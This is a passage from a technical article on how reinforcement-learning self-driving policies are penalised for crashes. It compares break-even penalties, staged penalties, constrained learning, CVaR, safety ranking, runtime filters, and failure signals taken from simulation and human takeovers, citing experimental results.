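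action = (1 − λ) × basic model's action + λ × new action

λ can stay near 0 where the basic model does well and rise towards 1 where it does badly. The car therefore starts out driving sensibly instead of swerving at random. Yang and colleagues report that this method learned more efficiently and drove better than either imitation or reinforcement learning alone, in simulation and on a real vehicle.

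Their experiment supports starting from a competent policy, but it doesn't show that this is enough when the crash penalty is realistic. Their penalty was only 5 points, while the car earned 10 for reaching the destination and more for progress along the way. They also passed every action through an optimizer with built-in safety constraints, so the penalty was not the only thing preventing collisions. Even if imitation brings the crash rate down to one trip in 1,000, driving is worthwhile only for r below 999, so with a penalty of a million the car would still learn to stay parked.

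The second method, raising the penalty in stages, could cover the rest. Driving remains worthwhile as long as r is below 1/q − 1 for the policy's current crash rate:

| Current crash rate | Largest r at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

Knox and colleagues argue that the true penalty should stay fixed throughout training, because it describes the task, which doesn't change as the car improves. They treat the temporarily lower crash penalty as shaping. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the shaping ends, and the best-scoring policies are the same as they would be without it.

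This guarantee covers which policies score best, not whether training will find them. If the penalty rises faster than the driving improves, the car goes back to staying parked. The last stages are the hardest, because a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips provides very few crashes to learn from, and the huge penalty for each one makes the updates erratic. Knox and colleagues did not test the method. They left it to future work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

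Some developers penalize standing still instead, as Khanzada and Kwon did. This can get cars moving, but it also raises the crash risk that a trained car will take. If parking scores −1 rather than 0 in the simple scheme, the break-even crash probability doubles to 2/(1 + r). Penalizing slowness doesn't always work, though. One variant that Khanzada and Kwon tested averaged only about 1 km/h and completed no trips in either test town, even though it lost points for being slow. They attribute this to a training objective that distorted what the network learned about the scene, so a car may fail to move for reasons unrelated to the crash penalty.

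### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers often set the penalty by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked how the rewards in their survey were designed, and all eight research teams that answered described much the same process. The teams wrote a weighted sum of terms such as progress and collisions, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until they liked the result.

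Many crash penalties are probably small because a researcher who sees the car sitting at the kerb lowers the penalty until it moves. The final penalty then mostly reflects how badly the policy drove early in training, rather than how bad a crash is. The penalty should rise as the policy improves, but by then the car drives and the researcher has little reason to change the reward again.

A reward tuned by trial and error may also be suited to the algorithm, roads and length of training run used to tune it, with unknown effects elsewhere. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which means they use it in conditions it wasn't tuned for. Tuning this way also biases comparisons between algorithms, because the reward is fitted to the weaknesses of the algorithm used for tuning.

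They accept two kinds of adjustment. Researchers may tune shaping rewards freely if they define them separately from the true reward, because shaping is a teaching aid and not part of the task. Researchers may also change the true reward when watching a policy shows them that the reward misdescribes what they want. For example, they could add passenger comfort after noticing that a car brakes hard enough to frighten its passengers, but they should not reduce the crash penalty just to get a stationary car to move.

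### Pricing outcomes in money

Designers are tempted to tune a driving reward partly because it combines things with no common unit, such as metres, seconds and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of them in money. The return of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the drive affects, and designers would not need separate weights. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car this way, although researchers have used monetary rewards for stock trading and tax collection.

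Governments already put a dollar value on preventing a death, which makes a fatal crash easier to price. This value, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If a million people would each pay $11.60 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the value is $11.6 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020.

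Suppose, for illustration, that a trip is worth $20 to the passenger after costs. Dividing $11.6 million by $20 gives r = 580,000 for a fatal crash, not far from the million in the break-even example. The same $11.6 million can be used to judge small risks taken to save time. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving one second is worth about half a cent, which justifies an added risk of death of only about one in two billion.

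But breaking even is a weak standard. One death per 580,000 trips of five miles is one per 2.9 million miles, which is far deadlier than ordinary American traffic. That rate breaks even because the calculation compares driving with not travelling at all, whereas most passengers could take a taxi with a human driver. A self-driving car that makes the same trip $5 cheaper is the better choice only if it adds less than one in 2.3 million to the risk of death. A developer therefore has to choose the right alternative to compare the car with, as well as the right price for a crash.

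Many other outcomes have no set price. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or even prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. The value of arriving depends on things the car doesn't know, such as whether a passenger heading for a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or a snack. Rewarding each metre of progress is also a problem, because a service that always drops people halfway would score as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Developers also have to avoid counting the same damage twice, for example by including repairs in both the collision penalty and the running costs. Someone must also decide whose losses count, and how much.

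Setting the penalty in dollars also doesn't make the policy easier to train. Early in training, a possible loss of $11.6 million against a gain of $20 would keep the car parked, just as a penalty of 580,000 points would. Even a developer who set every dollar value correctly would still need a competent starting policy, a penalty that rises in stages, or a direct limit on the crash rate instead of a dollar penalty.

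## Alternatives to a fixed penalty

Developers can also discourage crashes without setting a fixed penalty for each one. They can end the drive at the crash, so that the car loses the points it would have earned afterward, or set a maximum crash rate and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty. They can train on the worst drives instead of the average one, rank safety above progress, or add a separate program that blocks dangerous actions before the car takes them. All of these methods still include a number that someone has to choose, and with most of them the car still needs crashes to learn from.

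### Ending the drive

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy on a reward with one source of points, progress along the route. At each step the car receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole drive earns at most 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points while the car breaks a lesser rule. The speeding factor, for instance, falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit. If a one-second forecast shows the car hitting something, a factor of 0.5 applies for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

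An episode ends if the car collides with something, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route or barely moves for 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise.

On the 800-metre street, a clean drive scores 100, a crash at the 500-metre mark scores 62.5 − 1 = 61.5, and a parked car scores 0. Because crashing scores higher than staying parked, this reward fails the check by Knox and colleagues that compares the two. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an untrained policy wouldn't lose points by starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of future points, as under the 2017 CARLA reward.

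Discounting limits how much the car can lose in a crash. Jaeger and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with ten steps a second. At a steady 5 m/s on a one-kilometre route, the car earns 0.05 points a step, and its discounted future points add up to about 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. If it crashes, it loses those 5 points plus T, or 6 in all. Waiting for one second loses it about 0.5 points, so it would gain by accepting an immediate crash risk of up to 8% to save that second. The near-miss factor makes many such risks not worth taking. It halves the car's points for 50 seconds, a loss of about 2.5, so the car does better to wait for up to nearly seven seconds than to trigger it.

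Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. Roach's reward gives points at every step for matching a speed, position and heading computed by handwritten rules. This constant feedback makes early learning easier, but it also rewards waiting at red lights, where the correct speed is zero and a stationary car earns full speed points with no risk of a collision. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay still through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this later in training, but a fully trained one still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light.

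The table gives each reward's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The mini-batch is the number of steps the algorithm averages over for each update.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the car trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes, where it received high rewards for position and heading. The simpler reward needed the larger mini-batch to work well. With each reward at its best setting, the advantage of 38 over 34 is small given how much scores varied between training runs.

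The larger gain came from more training. Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel, and increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. The original Roach recipe scored 22, and CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. A hand-coded planner that was given information about each hazard in advance scored 73.

That deterrent disappears once the car has finished its route. Scenes in nuPlan keep running after that, and Jaeger and colleagues found that their policies then drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. They fixed this with a survival bonus, which spreads 60 of the 100 points evenly over the scene. With the bonus, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, the best of the purely learned planners they compared, though a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. In all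 these tests the simulator gave the policy the exact positions of other road users, and the researchers left real cars to future work.

### Limiting the crash rate

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price of a crash with a limit:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the policy's average return with no crash penalty, J_C is its average number of crashes per drive, and d is the highest rate the developer will accept. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies, one with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the other with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. If the cost limit is 8, only the second is acceptable, though ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first. With a fixed penalty, the second would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 20/7, or about 2.9, points per unit of cost, and a developer wouldn't know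 that figure in advance.

The usual method searches for the penalty during training. The policy maximizes J_R − λJ_C, and after each batch of drives the algorithm updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured crash rate − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while the car crashes too often. If λ rises so far that the car stays parked, the crash rate drops to zero and λ falls until driving is worthwhile again. *CRLLK* (2025) applied this method to lane keeping, with one multiplier for lane deviations and another for collisions. It tested the method in simulation and on a real vehicle, and reports longer distances, fewer lane deviations and fewer collisions than traditional approaches.

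The method works much less well when crashes are as rare as they should be. Suppose d is one crash per million drives, the policy meets that limit exactly, and the algorithm updates λ after every 10,000 drives. The probability that a batch contains no crash is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

So in about 99 updates out of 100, the measured rate is zero and λ falls slightly. In the remaining one, a single crash makes the measured rate one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, and λ jumps by 99 times the size of each earlier fall. The jumps and falls roughly cancel over many updates, but any one update provides very little information about the current policy. If the policy became ten times as dangerous, about 90% of updates would still include no crash and would lower λ.

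A high λ doesn't help much either, because in a batch without crashes it multiplies a cost of zero. The policy then improves only through the crash risk that the critic has already learned to predict. To be 95% confident that a policy meets the limit, a developer would need about three million drives without a crash, but collecting that many takes 300 updates, and the policy changes at each one.

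The multiplier can fail even with a much looser limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested it on simulated control problems, with a budget of 0.01 for predicted safety violations. On a pendulum, the best saved policy had a violation rate of 8%, and the final policies averaged 43% but varied greatly between training runs. On a quadrotor drone, the rates were 35% and 59%. Violations during training are much more serious on a public road than in a simulator. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that they can occur because the current λ may be too low to make the policy safe, even if λ later settles at the right value.

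A limit on the average crash rate also allows risk to be concentrated in a few situations. If one drive in 10,000 passes a particular blind junction, a policy could crash there 1% of the time and still meet a limit of one crash per million drives. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is unsuited to keeping a car safe in every situation, because it penalizes the combined violations from all of them. A network can instead set a separate multiplier λ(s) for each situation s. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning a car's path, λ(s) is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety, and effectively infinite where no action satisfies the constraint. This applies the penalty where it is needed, but the network has to learn the blind junction's multiplier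 from even fewer examples than are available for setting a single multiplier from all crashes.

### Training on the worst drives

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return of the worst share α of drives. With N drives,

CVaR_α = (sum of the αN lowest returns) / αN

If 5 of 10,000 drives end in crashes that score −1,000 each, and every other drive scores +1, the mean score over all drives is (9,995 − 5,000) / 10,000, or about 0.5, which looks acceptable. The worst 1% of drives consists of the 5 crashes and 95 ordinary drives, and its mean is (−5,000 + 95) / 100, or about −49.

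A slower policy might score only 0.3 for a completed drive but crash once in 10,000 drives. Its mean score would be 0.2, so training on the average would favour the faster policy. Training on CVaR would favour the slower one, because its worst 1% of drives would average −9.7, which is better than the faster policy's worst 1%.

In this example, CVaR has almost the same effect as a larger penalty. Averaging all 10,000 drives with a crash penalty of 100,000 also gives about −49 and −9.7. The developer still has to choose a number, but it is α instead of the penalty. CVaR is more useful when drives go badly in ways that have no penalty of their own, such as when the car gets stuck behind a van for the whole episode, because those drives also end up in the worst 1%.

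Training a policy on CVaR has two practical problems. *Return Capping* (2025) explains that the standard method discards every drive outside the worst α. If α is 1%, the policy learns from only 100 of every 10,000 simulated drives. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that the policy can't learn from drives that went well, a problem known as "blindness to success". *Return Capping* instead limits how much a good drive can score, so the algorithm can keep every drive.

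The other drawback appears when crashes are common. If an untrained policy crashes on half its drives, the worst 100 drives all score −1,000. They would still do so if the crash rate fell to 2%, so the algorithm can't detect the improvement. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) identifies this as a general failure, in which the policy gradient vanishes because the worst returns are all alike.

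*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests CVaR training in a simple driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader has a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. The plain CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy and did worse, even on CVaR, than ordinary training that optimizes the average result. A version that oversampled the leader's turns and emergency stops improved CVaR by 28% compared with the baselines. Its car kept a longer gap and used the accelerator and brake less often. However, the researchers had to know which rare events to oversample, which is much easier in a game where the leader has five possible actions than in traffic.

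### Ranking safety above progress

A weighted sum always lets enough progress make up for some danger. Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, doesn't. The car prefers action a to action b if

V_safety(a) > V_safety(b), or V_safety(a) = V_safety(b) and V_progress(a) > V_progress(b)

where each V is a separate forecast of future return.

Taken literally, the rule can keep the car from moving. If the forecast crash risk is 1.00% for moving off and 0.99% for staying put, the car stays put, however much progress it gives up. Forecasts from a neural network are noisy and almost never exactly equal, so progress would hardly ever affect the car's choice.

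In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank the driving objectives and allow a tolerance when comparing actions. Safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road) comes first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, a network predicts the whole distribution of returns for every action. The algorithm measures how far each distribution falls short of the best one available and treats two actions as equal if their shortfalls differ by no more than the tolerance. It removes the clearly worse actions, compares the rest on the next objective, and picks at random from those left at the end.

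They trained the policies at CARLA junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three junctions not used in training. The comparison policy used the same kind of network with a weighted sum. Full traffic means the maximum number of vehicles allowed in the tests.

| Method | Collisions, half traffic | Collisions, full traffic | Success, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 53.8% | 43.4% |
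| Priority, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Priority, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 35.3% | 63.7% |
| Priority using CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 44.8% | 73.8% | 22.4% |

With the tighter tolerance, the priority order cut collisions in full traffic by about a third and got more cars across, but the car still collided in more than a third of its attempts. Putting safety first only means choosing the action with the best safety forecast. That forecast can be wrong, or every remaining action can already be dangerous. The algorithm did poorly when it compared actions by CVaR instead of the whole distribution (last row), which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to the information lost in reducing a distribution to a single number.

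*LexiSafe* (2026) compared priorities with a weighted sum more directly, training on recorded data from the MetaDrive simulator. Its method first minimizes crashes, then minimizes speeding, then improves the reward. A weighted sum didn't reach the same level of safety at any crash weight tested, and raising the weight didn't reliably reduce violations. However, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) turns its priority order back into weights and warns that ranking progress last can produce a car that never moves. A developer who uses priorities still has to tune either a tolerance or where progress ranks.

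### Blocking unsafe actions

A runtime safety filter sits between the policy and the controls. It checks each proposed action, lets it through if it is safe and replaces it if it isn't. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a common version called a safety layer, which finds the closest acceptable action:

minimize ½|a − a_proposed|² subject to c + g·a ≤ d

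c is the current cost, g is a learned estimate of how the action changes it, and d is the limit. If c is 0.2, d is 0.5 and each m/s² of acceleration adds 0.2 to the cost, a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² is reduced to 1.5 m/s².

A safety filter has to check further ahead than the next tenth of a second. If a car needs 10 metres to stop and is 10 metres from a stationary queue, holding its speed for another tenth of a second won't cause a collision in that time, but will make one unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe set as the situations from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter overrides only actions that would take the car out of that set.

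They proved that a policy trained and used with a perfect filter of this kind can score as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. This contradicts the common view that filters necessarily reduce performance.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in the safe set, which is a lot to assume in traffic. An oncoming driver can swerve across the centre line too late for anyone to react, so a filter that allowed for everything physically possible would hardly ever let a car onto a two-way road. Developers therefore have to assume limits on what other drivers will do, and the guarantee holds only while those drivers stay within them.

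Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car robot among fixed obstacles. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the robot could then reach a safe state. It had no safety violations in five training runs, and the policies scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. The second used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either constrained reinforcement learning or ending the episode at each violation. The first filter's perfect record depended on a stationary robot always being safe in this environment, which is not true of a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway.

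Filters also have to work quickly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with junctions, notes that correcting an unsafe action directly may take hundreds of iterations. Its method first uses a Lagrange multiplier to get close to a safe action, then corrects the result only if the predicted risk is still too high.

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to drive safely by itself. Suppose it always proposes full speed towards the stationary queue and the filter always brakes at the last moment. The car never crashes, so the policy has no crashes to learn from. If the reward doesn't include comfort either, the policy has little incentive to brake earlier. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy can become dependent on the filter and perform badly without it, but doesn't treat this as a problem if the filter is always present.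 However, a filter on a real car relies on sensors, and if they miss a pedestrian, the filter will approve an action that hits them. The policy is then the only remaining protection, and it hasn't been trained to avoid crashes without the filter.

What the policy learns depends partly on which action the algorithm records. If the policy proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes, recording "accelerate" along with the safe result teaches the critic that accelerating there is harmless, which is true only with the filter in place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the critic should learn from the action the car carried out. *Safety Filtering While Training* says that algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own choices must record the proposed action, while those that can reuse other data may record either.

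Changing the filter after training is risky for the same reason. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies that did not account for a filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so control switched back and forth between the policy and the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with the same filter they will use afterwards, and their policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. A driving developer could also deduct a few points for every override, which would give the policy a reason to brake before the filter does, but the developer would then have one more penalty to set.

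## Where the failure signal comes from

Almost every method of discouraging crashes requires examples of failure. Developers can get these by crashing a simulated car, logging the moments when a human driver takes over, reusing failures already on record, or crashing a real vehicle on purpose.

| Source | Cost of one failure | Realism | Danger | What the signal tells the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
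| Simulated crash | Computing time | As good as the simulator's traffic, physics and images | None | The policy's own actions led to a collision in the simulator |
| Human takeover | A supervising driver's time | Real road and sensors, but no crash | Some | The driver disliked what the car was doing, and what the driver did instead |
| Recorded failure | Mostly data processing | Real events, often with an incomplete record | None added | What happened, but seldom what the car's sensors would have seen |
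| Deliberate physical crash | Damage to the vehicle | Complete | Slight for a small drone, unacceptable for a car | When the impact came and what the camera saw before it |

### Simulated crashes

*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Waymo and UCLA, describes a network that controls every road user in a scene at once. The network was built to simulate realistic traffic for testing self-driving software, not to drive Waymo's robotaxis, but a training update works in much the same way for a single car. The researchers first trained the network by imitation on 486,000 recorded scenes. At each step, it predicted each road user's next move by choosing from 169 possible accelerations.

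The reinforcement learning then starts with a rollout. The algorithm gives the network one second of a recorded scene, and the network continues it alone. The network picks an acceleration for every road user, the algorithm calculates the new positions, and the network's own choices become part of its next input. A small steering error therefore carries over into later steps, which doesn't happen when a network only predicts a human driver's next move.

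Next comes the scoring. At each step, a road user receives

r = −(distance from its recorded position) − λ × (1 if it overlaps another road user, otherwise 0)

Suppose a car drifts 1.5 metres from its recorded path and clips a van, and the collision penalty λ is 2. The reward at that step is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, about 60% of that, or −2.1, counts toward the return of an action taken ten steps earlier.

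These rewards are never positive, so using the raw returns would make nearly every action less likely. Peng and colleagues therefore subtract the training batch's average return from each return and divide the result by the standard deviation. If the average is −12 and the standard deviation is 6 (illustrative figures), an action with a return of −21 scores −1.5 and one with a return of −6 scores +1. The algorithm makes the first action less likely and the second more likely before the next rollout.

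The experiments used several values of λ on a network with a million parameters. The collision score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the simulated collisions match the recordings, so a score of 0.863 doesn't mean that 86.3% of cars avoided a crash.

| Training | Collision score | Average distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.544 | 6.3 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 0.834 | 2.4 m |
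| Fine-tuned, λ = 2 | 0.863 | 2.4 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 5 | 0.844 | 2.8 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 10 | 0.831 | 3.1 m |

Most of the improvement came without a collision penalty. Training the network on its own mistakes, with a reward for staying near the recorded path, improved it from 0.544 to 0.834, and the best penalty added only 0.029. A penalty of 10 gave a slightly worse collision score than no penalty. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because distance from the path gives useful feedback at every step, while collisions are sparse and noisy.

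Starting from imitation mattered a great deal, since a network trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 0.239. The fine-tuned network also did better than an imitation-only network ten times its size, which scored 0.673 before fine-tuning and 0.877 after it.

Developers no longer have to build this loop themselves. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) introduced AlpaGym, an open-source tool that connects a driving policy to the company's simulator, AlpaSim. AlpaSim uses scenes reconstructed from real drives and gives the policy camera images instead of exact positions. AlpaGym's default algorithm, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same scene and makes the actions in the better ones more likely, without using a critic.

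NVIDIA's how-to guide suggests a simple first reward of +1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from the recorded path. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a route, a crash halfway scores −9.5, ignoring the small distance term. This is below the 0 for staying parked, so the reward passes the check that compares the two. But driving still scores higher on average than parking for any policy that crashes on fewer than 1/(1 + 9.5), or 9.5%, of its trips. NVIDIA presents the reward as a starting point and advises adding terms for whatever failures turn up.

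The guide's example policy has 10 billion parameters, a thousand times as many as the larger of the two Waymo networks, and training it takes at least two graphics processors. The full set of scenes fills about 1.5 terabytes. The processors and storage are expensive for a hobbyist but cost far less than crashing cars. The guide includes no driving scores from before and after training, so it is evidence that the loop is practical, but not that the loop makes this policy safer.

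### How simulator errors become wrong lessons

A training algorithm penalizes a crash whether the car's driving or a flaw in the simulator caused it. In replayed traffic, for example, recorded vehicles don't react to the car being trained, so one can hit it from behind when it brakes early. The penalty for that collision makes the car less likely to brake early. On a real road, the driver behind would probably have slowed down, so the penalty has made the car more dangerous.

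Counting only at-fault collisions removes this false penalty, and making the other vehicles react removes its cause. AlpaGym includes a learned traffic model for this purpose, and other simulators use copies of the policy or deliberately aggressive drivers. But reactive traffic can also be unrealistic. If the simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, the policy is rewarded for pushing into small gaps, and the crashes this would cause on a real road rarely happen in simulation.

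If a simulator's physics is wrong, a policy can learn to avoid crashes with movements that a real car can't make. Peng and colleagues warn that their simple motion model can produce such movements. The model adds each chosen acceleration, up to 6 m/s² along either axis, to the vehicle's motion without checking which way the wheels point. A stationary car could therefore slide 3 metres sideways in one second, almost the width of a lane. The reward for staying near the recorded path discourages the worst cases.

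*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in lighting, textures and sensor noise to the reasons simulator-trained policies drive worse on real roads. For example, a policy might brake reliably for simulated pedestrians but much less reliably for real ones at dusk.

A simulator's errors are also hard to measure. Peng and colleagues ran 64 versions of a planner in traffic controlled by their networks to test whether the simulation ranked them correctly. Nobody can send 64 planners through the same moment of real traffic, so the researchers used the ranking from replayed traffic as the reference. Fine-tuning the larger network raised the rank correlation with that reference from 0.845 to 0.866, where 1 is perfect agreement. The improvement is small, and the reference includes the false rear-end collisions that reactive traffic is supposed to remove.

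### Human takeovers

When a supervising driver takes control of a real car, the road, the sensors and the other drivers are also real. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a policy almost entirely from such takeovers. They fitted a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, with one forward-facing camera and trained a network, starting from random weights, to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road.

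The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The return was therefore roughly the distance covered before the takeover. Takeovers had no separate penalty; as in CaRL, the car lost the reward it would have earned by continuing.

The best version, which first compressed each camera image into a short code, drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 training episodes, or about 15 minutes. A version that worked from the raw image needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to intervene once in the test. A car that just drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers, or one about every 23 metres. Following an empty lane at walking or jogging pace is an easy task, but Kendall and colleagues say no one had trained a full-sized car this way before.

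They also noted that the signal weakens as the policy improves, because a better policy causes fewer takeovers. A car rewarded for distance driven without intervention also has an incentive to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic, if it can choose its own route.

### Why a takeover is a guess

A collision is an observed event, but a takeover shows only that the driver believed something bad was about to happen. The takeover also prevents anyone from finding out whether the driver was right. If the driver brakes and the car stops two metres short of a cyclist, the policy might otherwise have hit the cyclist, or it might have braked half a second later and stopped safely.

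Some takeovers happen for reasons other than danger. Kendall and colleagues often had to end an episode because another driver wanted to use the road. They gave the safety driver an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Without it, the algorithm would have treated the safety driver's courtesy as a failure by the car.

Larger collections have the same problem. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, gathered takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of them, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Missing a turn is a failure for the passenger, but treating it as a near-crash would teach the policy that safe driving was dangerous.

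Drivers can also step in too late or miss a danger altogether. A log without a takeover may therefore mean that the policy drove well or that the driver wasn't paying attention, and the signal doesn't distinguish the two. A developer could rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the policy keep driving, which gives some idea of whether the takeover was needed but reintroduces the simulator's errors.

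### Learning from the correction

Unlike a crash, a takeover provides a record of what a human did instead. Later methods use this correction as well as the fact that the driver intervened.

Li and colleagues have no reward for progress or collisions at all. When the human overrides the policy, their algorithm gives the human's action a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1. It then spreads these values to moments without a takeover. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the rule is

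value of this action = γ × value of the next action

With γ = 0.99, an action gets a value of −0.99 if it leads to a situation where the policy's next action is worth −1, and the action before it gets about −0.98. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the earlier actions that lead to a takeover as well as the last one. Li and colleagues tested the method in the MetaDrive simulator, where people intervened with a steering wheel, and on an unmanned ground vehicle. They report that the vehicle learned to drive within a practical amount of training time. The method assumes that the human was right to intervene and chose a good action, since every correction gets the full +1.

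*TakeAD* (2025) starts from a policy trained by imitation. Its takeovers come from an expert in a simulator, not from human drivers on real roads. The method adds them to the imitation data, then uses preference optimisation to make the expert's behaviour more likely relative to the behaviour that led to the takeover. Ren and colleagues point out that such comparisons become less reliable over several seconds. The car never finishes the rejected plan, so its outcome is unknown.

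The paper's method deals mainly with drivers who intervene late. The policy plans six seconds ahead, and the usual training target is the path the car took. If the driver intervenes three seconds into that path, the first half of the target is the policy's own bad driving and the second half is an emergency correction, so a policy that copies it learns to wait and then swerve.

Ren and colleagues shift the correction earlier in steps of half a second. In a car travelling at 10 m/s, a one-second shift starts the swerve about ten metres further back. They discard a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30 degrees. Some shifted paths still leave the road, because the driver's movements suited the road further ahead. The method therefore adds the policy's own plans and random variations on them as alternatives, in case the original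 plan was fine.

A second network scores all these candidates. It learns from normal driving, from the human driving after each takeover, and from a rule that lowers the scores of recorded paths that contain a takeover. A candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. The policy then trains on the revised targets.

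With 11,162 takeovers, this method raised the success rate from 70.87% to 81.60% in scenes reconstructed from real drives, while copying the drivers directly raised it to only 75.30%. The new method cut failures by about 37%, and direct copying cut them by about 15%. This is good evidence that the timing of corrections matters, although the tests took place in a simulator. The method also marks down every path with a takeover, whether or not the driver needed to intervene, so needless takeovers probably still do some harm.

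### Failures from recorded scenes

*RefineDrive* retrains a policy on its own failures. The scenes come from real drives in the NAVSIM data, but the collisions happen only in a simulator.

The first stage collects the failures. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained by imitation plans four seconds of driving in each training scene, and the simulator identifies the unsafe plans.

In the second stage, the method writes a diagnosis and finds a correction. For a collision, the diagnosis gives the time, the type of object and its place in the camera image. If the method can't reliably locate the object in the image, it discards the case, so that the policy isn't trained to respond to an object that its camera input may not show. The correction comes from a bank of human paths, grouped by shape. The method starts with the group most like the failed plan and takes the closest path that is safe in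 the current scene. If the policy went round a parked van slightly too tightly, the correction will probably be a slightly wider route round the van rather than a stop behind it.

The third stage trains the policy on 32,650 of these records. Given the scene and the failed plan, it has to produce the diagnosis and then the corrected path. In the fourth stage, it practises with GRPO on the reward

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)S + 0.25FP

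F is 1 if the plan passes all three tests, for collisions, leaving the road and time-to-collision, and 0 if it fails any of them. S is a safety score and P measures progress, both between 0 and 1. A plan that fails earns at most 1 point, while a plan that passes earns between 2 and 2.75.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
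| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections from the human driver in the scene | 98.6 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.2 |
| Closest safe corrections | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Closest safe corrections, then GRPO | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| GRPO without corrections | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

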